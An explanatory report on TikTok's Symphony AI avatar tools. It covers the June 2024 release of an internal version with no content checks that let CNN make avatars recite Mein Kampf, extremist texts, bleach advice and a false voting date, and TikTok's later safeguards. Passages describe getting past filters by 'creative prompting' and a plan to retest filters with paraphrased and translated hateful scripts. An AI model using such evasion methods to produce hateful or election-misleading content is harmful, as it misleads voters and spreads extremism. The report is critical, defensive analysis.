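# TikTok's Symphony AI avatars and the June 2024 release of a version without safeguards

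## What TikTok Symphony is and how an avatar advertisement is made

TikTok Symphony is a set of generative AI tools that businesses use to make advertisements for TikTok. One tool produces digital avatars, which are video likenesses of real people that speak whatever script the user types. TikTok released the avatars in June 2024. Within days, CNN gained access to an internal version without safeguards, whose avatars would recite a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, as PetaPixel reported in *TikTok’s AI Video Generator Let Avatars Recite Hitler’s ‘Mein Kampf’* (2024). To understand how this could happen and what would have prevented it, readers need to know how the tool turns a script into a video and at which steps TikTok can intervene.

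ByteDance, a technology company based in Beijing, owned TikTok when Symphony came out. *TikTok World 2024* (TikTok, 2024) reported that TikTok had an audience of more than a billion people and that 7 million businesses were on the platform. In January 2026, a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps 19.9% took over TikTok's user data, recommendation algorithm and content moderation in the United States. TikTok's global business still runs advertising there through its own US companies, according to *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, an announcement from Silver Lake, one of the investors. ByteDance wholly owns those companies, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, counted advertising among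 the things that ByteDance got to keep. Symphony is an advertising product, so ByteDance presumably still controls it, while the joint venture decides what American users may post. The announcement does not specify whether ByteDance or the joint venture reviews advertisements.

### The launches of May and June 2024

TikTok presented Symphony on 22 May 2024 at TikTok World, its yearly product event for advertisers, as a suite that would help with everything from writing a script to producing a video and improving existing material. Social Media Today noted at the time that the suite mainly brought TikTok's existing AI tools together on one platform.

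The avatars came almost four weeks later. TikTok's *Meet Symphony Avatars* (2024), dated 17 June, introduced Symphony Digital Avatars, a translation tool called Symphony AI Dubbing, and an advisory board of advertisers, agencies and creators. Some records merge the two launches. For example, the timeline in *Incident 790*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, gives the avatars' release date of 17 June as the date for Symphony itself. When CNN published its findings on 21 June, the avatars, the product at fault, had been public for four days and the wider suite for a month.

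In April 2024, two months before the avatars came out, the technology news site The Information reported that TikTok was discussing with advertisers a feature that would generate "virtual influencers" to star in videos and possibly compete with human creators for advertising deals. TikTok's staff had already tested such avatars and, according to the trade publication MediaPost, found that they turned fewer viewers into buyers than human influencers did and judged them not yet ready for use. MediaPost's *TikTok Expands Symphony Ad Suite With Digital Avatars, AI Language Dubbing* repeated that finding when the avatars came out in June, but gave no newer sales figures. It is not known whether the avatars had become better at selling by then or TikTok had decided to release them anyway.

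### Stock avatars and custom avatars

TikTok offers two kinds of avatar. It builds stock avatars from footage of paid actors who have licensed their likenesses for commercial use, and any eligible advertiser may pick one from a library. A custom avatar represents a particular creator or brand spokesperson and is made for that person or brand to use. TikTok said stock avatars were available in over 30 languages. Its dubbing tool, which detects the language of an existing video, transcribes and translates the speech, and produces a new soundtrack, covered fewer. VentureBeat listed ten at launch, including English, Japanese, Spanish, Turkish and Indonesian.

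Polet Production, a small company in the San Francisco Bay Area, told the New York Times that it had helped make around 40 of the stock avatars from smartphone footage of actors (*He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok*, 2025). TikTok said it did not work with the company directly.

A custom avatar takes more effort to make and comes with more controls. According to TikTok's July 2025 help page *How to generate a custom avatar with Symphony Creative Studio*, only the person it depicts can create the avatar. That person has to verify their identity, read a script aloud on camera, and upload more videos from which the system learns their voice and body language. TikTok emails them within one or two business days to say whether the avatar is ready. The owner can then share the avatar with other business accounts, see every video those accounts make with it, and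 delete the avatar. TikTok restricts the feature to select customers and does not offer it in the UK, the EU, Texas or Illinois. According to TikTok's *Announcing Symphony Creative Studio*, the owner also has to approve any video with a custom avatar before it is published.

Every custom avatar therefore has someone who can refuse a particular script, but TikTok describes no such step for stock avatars. The actor licenses their likeness once and advertisers choose the words later, so the actor depends on TikTok to set and enforce limits on what the avatar says.

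### Symphony Assistant is a different tool

Some accounts of the June 2024 lapse name the wrong product. PhoneArena, for example, attributed CNN's videos to Symphony Assistant, which is a chatbot. TikTok first offered it as Creative Assistant, before the Symphony suite existed, and renamed it when the suite arrived. It answers questions about trends and successful advertisements, suggests ideas, and drafts or revises scripts. Users can find it in TikTok Creative Center, a website with material for advertisers, or as an add-on in Adobe's design program Express. TikTok's *Supercharge content ideation with Symphony Assistant* (2024) lists nine languages for it. The instructions TikTok published in April 2025 amount to typing a question, sending it and waiting for an answer, and no step produces a video or an avatar.

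The avatars are part of Symphony Creative Studio, the web tool in which advertisers make AI video. Symphony Assistant, the chatbot, is a separate product, though an advertiser can ask it for a script and paste that into Creative Studio. Confusing the two leads to misidentifying the fault. If Symphony Assistant had produced the offending texts, the fault would have been in a language model that wrote hateful or dangerous things when asked, whereas the avatar tool did not need to write anything.

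### From typed script to finished video

The fullest public account of the process is TikTok's *How to create Avatar videos with Symphony Creative Studio*, a help page last updated in August 2025. A user goes through these steps:

1. Log in to Symphony Creative Studio on a desktop computer with a TikTok for Business account. Newcomers also complete a profile and accept TikTok's terms for generative AI.
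2. Open "Avatar videos", filter the library by appearance or style, and select an avatar.
3. Type the script. The editor can also translate it into another language, and the user can correct how the voice pronounces a word.
4. Pick a voice, then click a button that generates the speech and the captions.
5. Add pictures or footage of the product, music, stickers, text and transitions, and arrange them on a timeline.
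6. Export the video. Only at this stage does the software fit the avatar's lip movements to the speech. It also adds a label stating that the video is AI-generated.
7. Download the file, or send it to TikTok Ads Manager, the account system through which businesses buy and run advertisements.

The script exists as plain text before the video is made, so a check on the text could stop a bad script before the software renders the actor speaking it. TikTok states in a disclaimer that everything from Creative Studio will undergo "further moderation and policy reviews" on TikTok or in Ads Manager before publication. But at the last step a user can choose to download the video instead, and then has the finished file before any such review.

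These instructions date from more than a year after the lapse, and the June 2024 version was not identical. *Meet TikTok Symphony, our new Creative AI suite* (TikTok, 2024) describes four steps. First, the advertiser supplied product details, existing material or just a link to a product page, and Creative Studio generated draft videos to choose from in under a minute. Translation and dubbing came next. The advertiser could then add a stock avatar as narrator and choose its voice and accent, and finally edit the result and either download it or export it to Ads Manager. VentureBeat reported that advertisers could choose avatars by industry, clothing, posture (sitting, standing or taking a selfie) and setting, such as a street, an office, a bathroom or a makeup table.

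Access was narrower than it is now. Creative Studio was in beta, and VentureBeat reported that only select brands could use stock avatars, through TikTok's "Beta Club". Custom avatars had no release date yet, although the Vietnamese airline Vietjet was already testing one of its brand ambassador. TikTok had not announced prices, but by 2025 advertisers could use the avatars for free.

The product TikTok announced in June 2024 included both the download option and the automatic AI-generated label. Neither of TikTok's two announcements of 17 June mentions a check on what the user types before the avatar speaks it. The closest feature they describe would scan videos for "compliance issues" and fix them, but TikTok planned it for Ads Manager, which a video reaches only after the user has made it. The omission does not prove that the public version lacked a script check, because the announcements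 are marketing texts.

In both versions the avatar speaks only the text it is given. Craig Brommers, the marketing chief of the clothing company American Eagle, told the New York Times that he had talked into a camera for five to seven minutes about anything, after which he could "program 'Craig' to say anything I wanted to". A chatbot's developer can train the model to refuse some requests, which provides an imperfect safeguard. Speech synthesis and lip-syncing have no comparable stage, because they turn any sentence into sound and movement in the same way, even one that praises a massacre. Any limit on what a user can make the avatar say therefore has to come from a separate check that TikTok builds around the tool.

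This is true of the avatar but not of everything in Symphony. The feature that The Information described in April 2024 would have written the script from an advertiser's prompt. Creative Studio also automatically composed parts of the drafts it made from a product link. *TikTok adds new AI creation tools for marketers* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the launch of Symphony Agent, which writes storyboards and scripts for whole campaigns. *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Symphony Agent gained the latest Seedance video model in November 2026. Responsibility for the words is more mixed with such tools than with CNN's avatars, which spoke scripts that CNN had chosen.

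### Four places where TikTok can stop misuse

Between the login page and the viewer's screen there are four points at which TikTok can prevent or limit a harmful avatar video.

The access check determines which accounts can open the tool. In June 2024, only selected advertisers were supposed to have access, but the version CNN reached was open to personal accounts, according to the AI Incident Database. For Symphony Agent, access depends on how much the linked account spends on advertising. Such a rule keeps outsiders away and makes misuse easier to trace to a business, but it doesn't restrict what an admitted advertiser types.

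The content check does this by moderating what a user enters and what the tool produces before the user receives the video. For example, according to TikTok's help page *About Symphony Agent in Symphony Creative Studio* (November 2026), the system blocks text and images that break the rules before it generates anything. Once a user has passed the access check, the content check is the only one of the four that can prevent a harmful video from being made or from reaching that user's hard drive.

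The AI-generated label is a visible notice that somebody made the video with AI. Press reports from 2024 often call it a watermark. It is meant to let viewers know that the person on screen never spoke these words, which matters a good deal when that person is a real, recognisable actor. The label does not block any content, and it works only while it stays on the video.

TikTok reviews a video before publication, when someone tries to post it or run it as an advertisement. This review can catch what the content check missed, and it also applies to videos made with other companies' tools. But it protects only TikTok's own platform, so an avatar video that someone downloads and posts on another site or sends to a group chat does not go through this review.

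## What CNN found in June 2024 and how TikTok explained it

TikTok launched its digital avatars on Monday, 17 June 2024. By that Friday, a CNN journalist had made them recite *Mein Kampf*, and TikTok had shut down the version of the tool he used. The Verge's *TikTok’s AI tool accidentally let you put Hitler’s words in a paid actor’s mouth* (2024; full text in the AI Incident Database) says this happened because TikTok had built one version of the tool for advertisers but mistakenly posted a link to an internal version without safeguards.

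### From the launch to CNN's report

Jon Sarlin of CNN opened the internal version with his personal TikTok account, although the advertisers' version required a TikTok Ads Manager account. He entered several scripts that no advertiser would be allowed to run and got a finished video for each. TikTok withdrew access after CNN asked about the videos. CNN reported the findings on 21 June. Sarlin described the test and showed some of the videos on X the same day, according to PhoneArena.

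Only the launch and the report have firm dates. The Verge and PetaPixel do not report when or on which page TikTok posted the link, or how Sarlin found it. Sarlin wrote in a post reproduced by PetaPixel that TikTok "pulled access after CNN asked them about it", which suggests that TikTok had not noticed the problem, or at least had not acted on it, until a journalist got in touch.

### What the avatars recited

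The press reports name five scripts:

- An excerpt from *Mein Kampf*, the book in which Hitler set out his antisemitic ideology and his political programme.
- Osama bin Laden's "Letter to America", in which the al-Qaeda leader justified killing American civilians. TikTok already had a history with this text. In 2023, users recited it in videos and recast it as an anti-imperial treatise in light of the war in Gaza, according to Creative Collaboration's *Neo-Nazi content, including Hitler speeches, spread via TikTok’s AI tools* (2024).
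- The "Fourteen Words", a white supremacist slogan that takes its name from its length.
- Advice to drink bleach, which is poisonous.
- An instruction to vote on the wrong day.

A stock avatar delivered these lines, and Sarlin described its manner as "peppy".

Some of the five scripts would be harder for a content check to catch than others. The slogan, the book and the letter are published texts, so even simple software could recognise them by comparing a script with a list of known passages. To catch the bleach advice, a check would have to identify what the sentence recommends. The voting script is harder still, because it may contain no suspicious words. A check would need the correct election date, or would have to treat every script about voting dates as suspect.

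Sarlin concluded that TikTok had placed "zero content restrictions" on the tool. He could only know that it had accepted what he typed, and neither The Verge nor PetaPixel reports how many scripts he tried. But his conclusion is reasonable, since it is hard to imagine a working filter that lets through both *Mein Kampf* and the Fourteen Words.

### The voting script and the four checks

The video that gave the wrong voting day shows how few safeguards the tool had. A personal account was enough to open it, so the access check had failed before Sarlin entered any text.

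A content check could then have compared the script with TikTok's election rules before the software made the video. The internal version had no such check. It processed a script with a false voting date like any other, and Sarlin received a video of an actor speaking it.

The video also lacked the AI-generated label that, according to The Verge, the advertisers' version adds. A label would have been a weak substitute for checking the script, because viewers who know that a presenter is artificial can still believe a false date.

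CNN did not test the remaining safeguard, TikTok's review before publication, because it did not post the videos on TikTok. A newsroom has good reason not to publish false voting information just to see whether a platform will catch it. CNN therefore documented failures in access control, content checking and labelling, but produced no evidence about whether the review worked.

### Did anyone post such videos on TikTok?

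Posts by other users could have filled this gap, and two articles give the impression that such posts existed. *TikTok's AI avatars speak Hitler's words*, from the German technology news site heise online, reported that users had posted videos with extremely questionable content and that the videos remained after TikTok withdrew the tool. Creative Collaboration wrote in September 2024 that the leak had "led to the circulation of several AI-generated videos".

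Neither article identifies a post, an account or a number of views. heise online attributes its account to CNN, but it also cites The Verge, which states that CNN did not post its videos to TikTok. TikTok indicated the same when it described what would have happened "if CNN had attempted to upload" them. The examples in both articles also match CNN's. heise online mentions Hitler quotes and bleach, and Creative Collaboration mentions *Mein Kampf* and bin Laden's letter.

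Both articles are most likely describing the clips Sarlin showed on X, which circulated there as part of a news story. The videos remain only in the sense that taking a tool offline does not delete copies people already have. TikTok acknowledged that a small number of users had created content with the internal version, so someone other than Sarlin may have made and posted a harmful video. But without an example, the claim that such videos spread on TikTok is unsupported.

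The same caution applies to the AI Incident Database, which lists the lapse as Incident 790 but adds no independent evidence of harm. The entry lists TikTok users and the general public as allegedly harmed, and an automatic classification places the case under exposure to toxic content. The entry is based on two articles, from The Verge and PetaPixel. Both draw on CNN's test and TikTok's reply, and neither describes anyone who came across one of the videos on TikTok.

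### Why this was a release error

Nothing in the coverage suggests that Sarlin used a jailbreak. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model trained to refuse it complies anyway, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. Sarlin wrote that "any words we put in created a video". The avatar tool was working as built, and the fault lay in letting the public use it in that state.

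heise online drew a similar line between TikTok's lapse and a well-known failure of Google's Gemini, which had depicted ordinary German soldiers of the Second World War as people of African and Asian origin. Gemini's developers had given it guidelines, and the guidelines led to absurd results. TikTok's internal version had no guardrails that could misfire.

The remedy also differs from that for a jailbreak. TikTok could end this lapse by closing one version of one tool, whereas a developer who learns of a jailbreak has to retrain the model or add a filter, and users then look for a new wording that works. But because Sarlin did not defeat a filter, CNN's test cannot show whether the version that advertisers used had a strong filter, a weak one or none. Somebody would have had to enter the same scripts in that version to find out, and the press reports do not mention anyone doing so.

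PhoneArena also considered whether TikTok had released the intended version but left out the filters. This fits the evidence less well. TikTok called the tool an internal testing version, and The Verge reported that the intended version remained available after the other one was gone. If TikTok had forgotten the filters in its public product, it would have had to repair or withdraw that product.

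The error was still significant. At least two things had to go wrong: somebody posted the link to an internal tool, and the tool accepted accounts from outside the company. The link would have done little damage if the tool had admitted only staff. An access check was the only protection the internal version could have had, and once it failed, nothing else stopped users from making whatever video they liked.

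### TikTok's statement

TikTok sent CNN a statement, which PhoneArena published in full. TikTok blamed a technical error, "which has now been resolved", for letting an extremely small number of users create content with an internal testing version for a few days. It said it would have rejected CNN's harmful content if CNN had tried to upload it. It also called itself "an industry leader in responsible AIGC [AI-generated content] creation" and promised to keep testing and building in the safety measures it applies to all its products before public launch. Laura Perez, a TikTok spokesperson, also made the main points to The Verge.

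The phrase "technical error" is consistent with TikTok's account of the mistaken link, but it explains very little. It could mean that someone published the wrong link, that a faulty access setting let outsiders into a test tool, or both. The AI Incident Database classifies the cause as human and unintentional, which seems right but incomplete, and this classification was also automatic. TikTok did not say in its statement what failed or why a version with no content check was reachable from a public link.

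TikTok's claim that only "an extremely small number of users" made videos is plausible. Users needed the link, the tool was new, and the press reports identify only one user, Sarlin. PetaPixel wrote that any TikTok user could create such videos, but that is consistent with few people finding the tool. TikTok gave no figure, though it presumably had records of which accounts had generated videos and perhaps of what they had typed. A count of accounts, videos and rule-breaking scripts would have shown whether the claim was true. The number of users is also a poor measure of the possible harm, since one person with a convincing video can reach a large audience.

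TikTok's estimate of "a few days" is about right if the link went up at the launch or soon afterwards, because CNN's report came four days after the launch. TikTok did not say when the exposure began or ended. The internal version may have been much older, because TikTok's staff were already testing avatars before The Information reported on them in April.

The claim that TikTok would have rejected the videos was never tested, but the wording of TikTok's rules supports it. The community guidelines that TikTok released on 17 April 2024 banned election misinformation that may result in voter interference. An earlier version, TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity*, expressly listed false claims about how, when and where to vote. The rules also prohibited promoting people who cause mass violence or spread hateful ideologies, including by sharing their manifestos, according to Media Matters, an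 American watchdog group. That would seem to cover both Hitler and bin Laden.

So TikTok was very probably right that the videos violated its policies, but there is reason to doubt that its moderators or software would have noticed. In September 2024 Media Matters found English-language audio of Hitler's speeches, apparently made with AI, that users had been posting on TikTok since at least 7 April. TikTok had removed some of it, but at least one account dedicated to such audio was still posting regularly. Creative Collaboration reported that TikTok removed the account of one known uploader after the findings came out. Because this was audio and not avatar video, it does not prove that CNN's clips would have got through, but it does show that TikTok could not count on catching everything its rules forbid. The claim that the clips "would have been rejected" is therefore too confident.

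TikTok's assurance about safety measures before public launch has some support. The Verge reported that the advertisers' version labelled its videos and let businesses write scripts "within TikTok's guidelines". But TikTok did not describe how it enforced those guidelines inside the tool. If it relied on reviewing finished advertisements, an advertiser could have downloaded a harmful video, as Sarlin could have.

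Judging by this assurance, TikTok may add safety measures only shortly before a launch. Earlier versions would then lack them, and their safety would depend entirely on keeping outsiders out. Another possibility is that the checks existed but testers had switched them off so that they could work without interruption. TikTok did not say which it was. Either way, a public product can have every safeguard its developer promises while outsiders can still open an unprotected version through a link.

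### The immediate fix

TikTok took down the internal version but did not withdraw the avatars. The version meant for advertisers stayed online, as The Verge made clear. Several other accounts are less clear. The AI Incident Database states that TikTok "removed the tool", heise online reported that TikTok replaced the faulty version with one that had regular guardrails, and PhoneArena understood that TikTok had pulled Symphony Assistant, the chatbot.

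Keeping the advertisers' version online was defensible. It was a separate version with a narrower group of users and automatic labels, and CNN had not shown that it would produce the same videos. If only the internal version was faulty, closing it ended the exposure, and suspending the avatars for every advertiser would have achieved little more. This reasoning assumes that the advertisers' version had the safeguards TikTok described, and outsiders had only TikTok's statements as evidence of that.

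Closing the internal version stopped people from making more videos with it, but did not prevent another unprotected version from becoming public in the same way. To prevent that, TikTok would have to change how it handles test versions, for example by admitting only staff accounts or by building the content check in from the start. Sarlin wrote that TikTok had not responded to CNN's follow-up question about how it would prevent "a mistake of this magnitude from happening again".

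## The checks TikTok has added to Symphony since 2024

Sarlin's unanswered question was about test versions, but TikTok has since published mostly about who may use the public product and what it won't generate. TikTok has loosened the access check and, at least for the newest tools, made the content check more elaborate.

### The custom-avatar rules of November 2024

On 14 November 2024, five months after the lapse, TikTok opened Symphony Creative Studio to everyone logged in with a TikTok for Business account. The Star's *TikTok launches AI-powered video platform to advertisers globally* (2024) reported this the next day. Some later coverage, including a report by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), places this step in an update on 13 May 2026, when TikTok again described the Studio as generally available.

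Custom avatars remained restricted to select advertisers. With this announcement, TikTok introduced the identity check and the owner's right to approve videos before they are released. It also promised to build each avatar only from approved footage, with the person's explicit consent, and to let only the owner and people the owner authorises use it. TikTok's 2025 instructions include a script for the person to read on camera, presumably to prevent anyone from enrolling another person with clips found online. TikTok attributes the feature's absence from Texas and Illinois to "local restrictions", probably meaning the two states' laws on biometric data.

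These rules protect people from impersonation, but they do not limit what owners make their own avatars say. The owner's approval is required only when a video is released publicly, so a business with access to someone's avatar could apparently make and download a video that the owner would have refused. The instructions do not explain how an owner approves or rejects a video.

### More users and more ways in

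In June 2024 the advertisers' version required a TikTok Ads Manager account, and only select brands could use the stock avatars. A year later, TikTok (2025) described the Studio as free with a TikTok for Business account. TikTok also made the avatars available in WPP Open, the marketing software of the advertising group WPP, and gave all WPP employees access.

Advertisers can now bypass the Studio's web page by using TikTok's *Symphony API*, which offers more than 2,000 avatars that speak an advertiser's own script. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests directly to another's. According to TikTok, one customer, High Stakes, produces over 6,000 advertisements in the time it once needed for about 150. In November 2026 TikTok released an updated API and gave advertisers broader access to AI usage tokens, as Hutchinson reported.

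So the access check now offers much less protection. Somebody who wanted to repeat Sarlin's test would need only a business account, not a misplaced link. An advertiser that makes thousands of videos at a time is unlikely to have a person read each script, so an automatic content check has to catch the bad ones, including those that arrive through outside software. TikTok offers developers technical documentation and a "sandbox" for testing their integrations, but its API page doesn't describe any moderation of scripts. TikTok may well send API requests through the same filters as everything else, though in June 2024 a misplaced link gave access to an unfiltered tool.

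### The first content check TikTok described

On 16 June 2025, almost exactly a year after the avatars came out, TikTok's *Creativity at Scale* (2025) promised "multiple rounds of safety review" of Symphony content, from the pictures or prompts a user supplies to the finished result. This is the earliest clear statement of a check inside the tools. TikTok was launching three tools at the time. Two make short clips from a text prompt or an image, and the third, Showcase Products, makes an avatar hold, wear or display a product from an uploaded picture.

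TikTok made this promise for Symphony content in general, so it ought to include avatar videos, but the promise did not mention scripts. An avatar script contains the exact words the avatar will speak, while a prompt describes a scene that the model then invents. TikTok's avatar instructions of August 2025 describe only moderation before publication.

TikTok probably screens avatar scripts, since it would make little sense to moderate the text typed into one tool but not another, especially after CNN's report. Any such check may predate June 2025. But TikTok has not plainly said that it screens these scripts, and advertisers can't learn from the instructions whether the software will reject a script or on what grounds.

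Users can translate a script and add captions, pictures and text overlays after typing it, so a filter that checks only the original script would miss a hateful caption added later. That is a good reason to also check the finished video before the user can download it.

### Seedance and the safeguards of 2026

Seedance is a family of ByteDance models that generate video with sound from text, images and reference clips. TikTok markets it to advertisers as Dreamina Seedance. It brought a different kind of risk to Symphony because a general video model could, without restrictions, show almost anyone doing almost anything, while a stock avatar shows an actor who agreed to appear.

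Seedance 2.0 was in Symphony by the middle of April 2026. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok integrates ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 video generation model*, reported the integration on 14 April, and Gutelle (2026), in *TikTok is turning ByteDance’s AI video generator in a brand’s best friend*, reported it on 16 April. TikTok's own help page about it also dates from April. PPC Land instead gives 13 May, the date on TikTok's overview of the suite, but TikTok was presenting the model again that month at its annual TikTok World event. Seedance 2.5 followed on 3 August.

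TikTok has restricted access to these models more than access to avatars. The Keyword reported in April that all paid TikTok advertisers could use Seedance 2.0. TikTok began offering version 2.5 only to some paid advertisers in certain markets, which it did not name.

TikTok's August announcement (2026) gives the company's fullest account of its content check. TikTok moderates the prompt, the reference files and the generated video. Each check can catch something the others miss, since a harmless prompt may accompany a hateful image, and two acceptable inputs may combine into an unacceptable video. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 50 reference files, up from 9, and TikTok said it had extended moderation to the larger range of images, video and audio.

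TikTok also blocks uploads of real faces, but it is unclear whether the block covers every model in Symphony. In June 2026, TikTok's *How to generate videos with Symphony Creative Studio* said that Seedance 2.0 would not accept pictures or videos with real faces as references, and advised users who needed them to choose a different model from the menu. At that point the block applied only to Seedance 2.0. In August TikTok listed it among Symphony's safeguards without stating whether the other models still accepted faces. A separate rule, which the June instructions do not tie to Seedance, rejects prompts that include the name or likeness of a public figure.

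TikTok also uses moderation filters from an outside safety partner, but it has not named the partner or explained what the filters look for. These filters are most useful if they make different mistakes from TikTok's own, which outsiders can't judge without knowing more about both.

Finally, TikTok reported that outside red-teaming partners had tested Seedance 2.0. Red-teamers are hired to try to make a system fail, for instance by finding a wording that gets a forbidden request past a filter. In April, MediaPost's *TikTok Expands 'Symphony,' Offers AI Video For Brands, Creators* quoted TikTok's statement that these partners had worked alongside its safety and intellectual property teams before the model reached advertisers. TikTok repeated the claim in June but did not include it in the August list of safeguards for version 2.5. It may have tested that version in the same way without mentioning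 it.

The following table compares what TikTok has stated for avatar videos with what it has stated for video made with Seedance.

| Safeguard | Avatar videos | Seedance video |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Any TikTok for Business account; custom avatars only for select advertisers | Paid advertisers for 2.0; select paid advertisers in select markets for 2.5 at launch |
| Check on what the user enters | Only the general promise about Symphony content; no explicit mention of scripts | Prompts and reference files |
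| Check on the generated video | Only the general promise | Yes |
| Protection of real people's faces | Licensed actors; identity check and consent for custom avatars | Uploads of real faces blocked |
| Outside partner's filters | Not stated specifically | Yes |
| Outside red-teaming | Not stated | Yes for 2.0; not mentioned for 2.5 |
| Review before publication | Yes | Yes |

The avatar column has gaps where TikTok has not publicly described a check, but the product may have more checks than the company has listed. In August TikTok described its safeguards as applying to Symphony, not just to Seedance, and that could include avatars. But PPC Land's report on the July 2026 avatar upgrade, which combined voiceover, product demonstrations and virtual try-on in one workflow, mentioned no new safeguard.

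### No test results

TikTok has not published how many attacks its red-teamers tried, how many succeeded, what it changed afterwards or how often any of its filters fail. Its phrase "extensive testing" leaves unclear how long the work took and whether it found serious problems. PPC Land noted that the company did not publish an evaluation method even for its claims about Seedance 2.5's picture quality, which are far less sensitive.

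The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that creative prompting could still get past Seedance's filters and produce "likeness-adjacent" characters, which evoke a real person or a film character without reproducing them exactly. The article did not name the testers or give a success rate. It covered the model around the time of its release in CapCut, ByteDance's video editing app, so Symphony's additional filters might have stopped some of those attempts. The report gives some reason to doubt that the face and copyright rules block everything they should, but little evidence about a filter for spoken scripts.

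There is even less evidence about avatar scripts. The trade press reports on Symphony's 2026 updates describe features and repeat TikTok's safety claims, but they do not mention anyone entering CNN's scripts in the public version.

Repeating CNN's test on the public version would be easy. A tester would need a business account, the five scripts from 2024, and paraphrases and translations of them, since a filter that detects *Mein Kampf* in English may miss a summary of it in Indonesian. The test should also include legitimate scripts that resemble the bad ones, such as an advertisement for bleach that warns people not to drink it, or a reminder with the correct election date, because a filter that blocked every mention of bleach or voting would stop CNN's scripts on those subjects but also block honest advertisers.

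### Are these measures a response to the 2024 lapse?

TikTok does not mention the lapse in its announcements of these measures. It announced the custom-avatar rules alongside the opening of the Studio, and the content checks alongside new video tools. This is consistent with its June 2024 promise to keep building in safety measures before public launches. Some of the people who designed the checks may have had CNN's videos in mind, but nothing TikTok has published establishes that.

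The rules about faces and copyrighted characters have a more immediate cause. In February 2026, a Seedance 2.0 video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral. Six major Hollywood studios sent cease-and-desist letters, according to The Next Web. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses, and ByteDance replied on 15 February that it was strengthening its safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the end of March, ByteDance announced the block on real faces and a block on copyrighted characters in CapCut. Seedance 2.0 was available in Symphony two weeks later.

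The Next Web called the face block a direct response to that controversy. This is mostly right, although ByteDance had started restricting faces before it publicly answered the union. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) reported on 10 February that early users could no longer upload photos of real people, one day after the model went viral. ByteDance gave no reason at the time. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, later reported that the system blocked uploads of celebrities' faces and made users verify their identity before generating videos of themselves. ByteDance was responding to Seedance, not to the earlier case of a stock avatar reading Hitler's words, though it may have been worried about Hollywood or about deepfakes more generally.

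The face and copyright rules also would not have prevented CNN's videos, because the actor had licensed his or her likeness and the problem was the scripts. Script moderation would have prevented them if it had worked and TikTok had built it into the version that CNN opened.

That proviso is the weak point, because none of the measures TikTok has announced covers how it stores, links to or restricts internal versions. Red-teaming may make such controls more important. If TikTok gives outside testers access to unfinished tools so that they can find faults before release, it has to keep everyone else out, which it failed to do in June 2024.

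## Labels, review and reuse after a video leaves the tool

Once a user exports an avatar video, Symphony's filters can no longer stop it. Viewers then depend on the markings TikTok attached to the file and on any review TikTok or another platform does when someone posts it. TikTok appears to label videos from its own tools fairly reliably, but other AI videos much less so. It has little control over what advertisers do with its avatars elsewhere.

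### What each marking does

The "AI-generated" label is for viewers. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared labelling on four platforms and found that TikTok shows all its labels directly, whereas Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs in the post's description, one or two clicks away. The label fails if someone crops it out or viewers overlook it.

Advertisers have a motive to remove the AI label. Miseviciute's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* reports that in experiments at Copenhagen Business School, emotional posts labelled as AI-generated scored about 46 points lower on emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. The article appeared on the site of Billo, a marketing company that promotes videos by human creators and so has an interest in that result.

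In its August 2026 announcement, TikTok described the invisible watermark as a way for the company to identify content made with Symphony. Other platforms presumably can't read it. The watermark is most useful when somebody crops the label off an avatar video and uploads the video to TikTok again, because TikTok can still recognise that it was made with Symphony and restore the label. The announcement gives no figures on how well the watermark survives editing or compression.

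Content Credentials are metadata recording how a file was made, with a cryptographic code calculated from the file's contents. If someone alters the video or the record, the two no longer match. Anyone can inspect the record on a public website called Verify, and other platforms can read it automatically and add their own label. But if someone deletes the whole record, there is nothing left to check, and a video without Content Credentials may be real or may come from an AI tool that never added them.

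TikTok adopted the standard in May 2024, a month before it released the avatars. Goldman (2024) reported in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials* that TikTok was the first social media company to agree to label uploads this way, and that it planned to embed the credentials in videos people downloaded from the platform. It seems to have done so. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts in September 2026, TikTok was the only one of the four platforms that consistently attached signals from its own labels to the files.

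In the same test, the platforms stripped most of the original markings from the files during upload, a problem TikTok can't fix alone. Signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read did tend to survive. An avatar video may therefore leave TikTok with its credentials intact but lose them on the first site where somebody posts it, and anyone who downloads it there gets a copy with less evidence of its origin.

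### How often TikTok labels AI videos

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, carried out the first large test of AI labelling in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. It declined to comment on the record but did not dispute the findings.

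TikTok has improved since. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* described a second test, with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, in which TikTok labelled about one third. Whether an item was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it. Toolmakers were partly to blame. Meta, for example, did not seem to add Content Credentials to its images. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the standards body IPTC, reported that Meta instead used a metadata field that IPTC maintains, which Instagram recognised in some images but TikTok did not.

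On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 realistic images and videos from ten AI tools to TikTok and checked them 24 hours later. TikTok had labelled 10, including the one from Meta. It missed both OpenAI files, even though they carried valid Content Credentials, so it evidently does not act on every signal it could read. The sample was small and came from a single account. Each test also used different tools, so the rise from one third to 59% is only a rough measure of progress.

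These were ordinary posts, and none of the published results singles out Symphony avatars, but the evidence on the company's own tools is favourable. TikTok labelled both files from ByteDance's CapCut, and the New York Times observed that avatar advertisements on TikTok carried a small "AI Generated" label. Videos from a company's own tools are the easiest to label, because the company knows they are artificial when it makes them.

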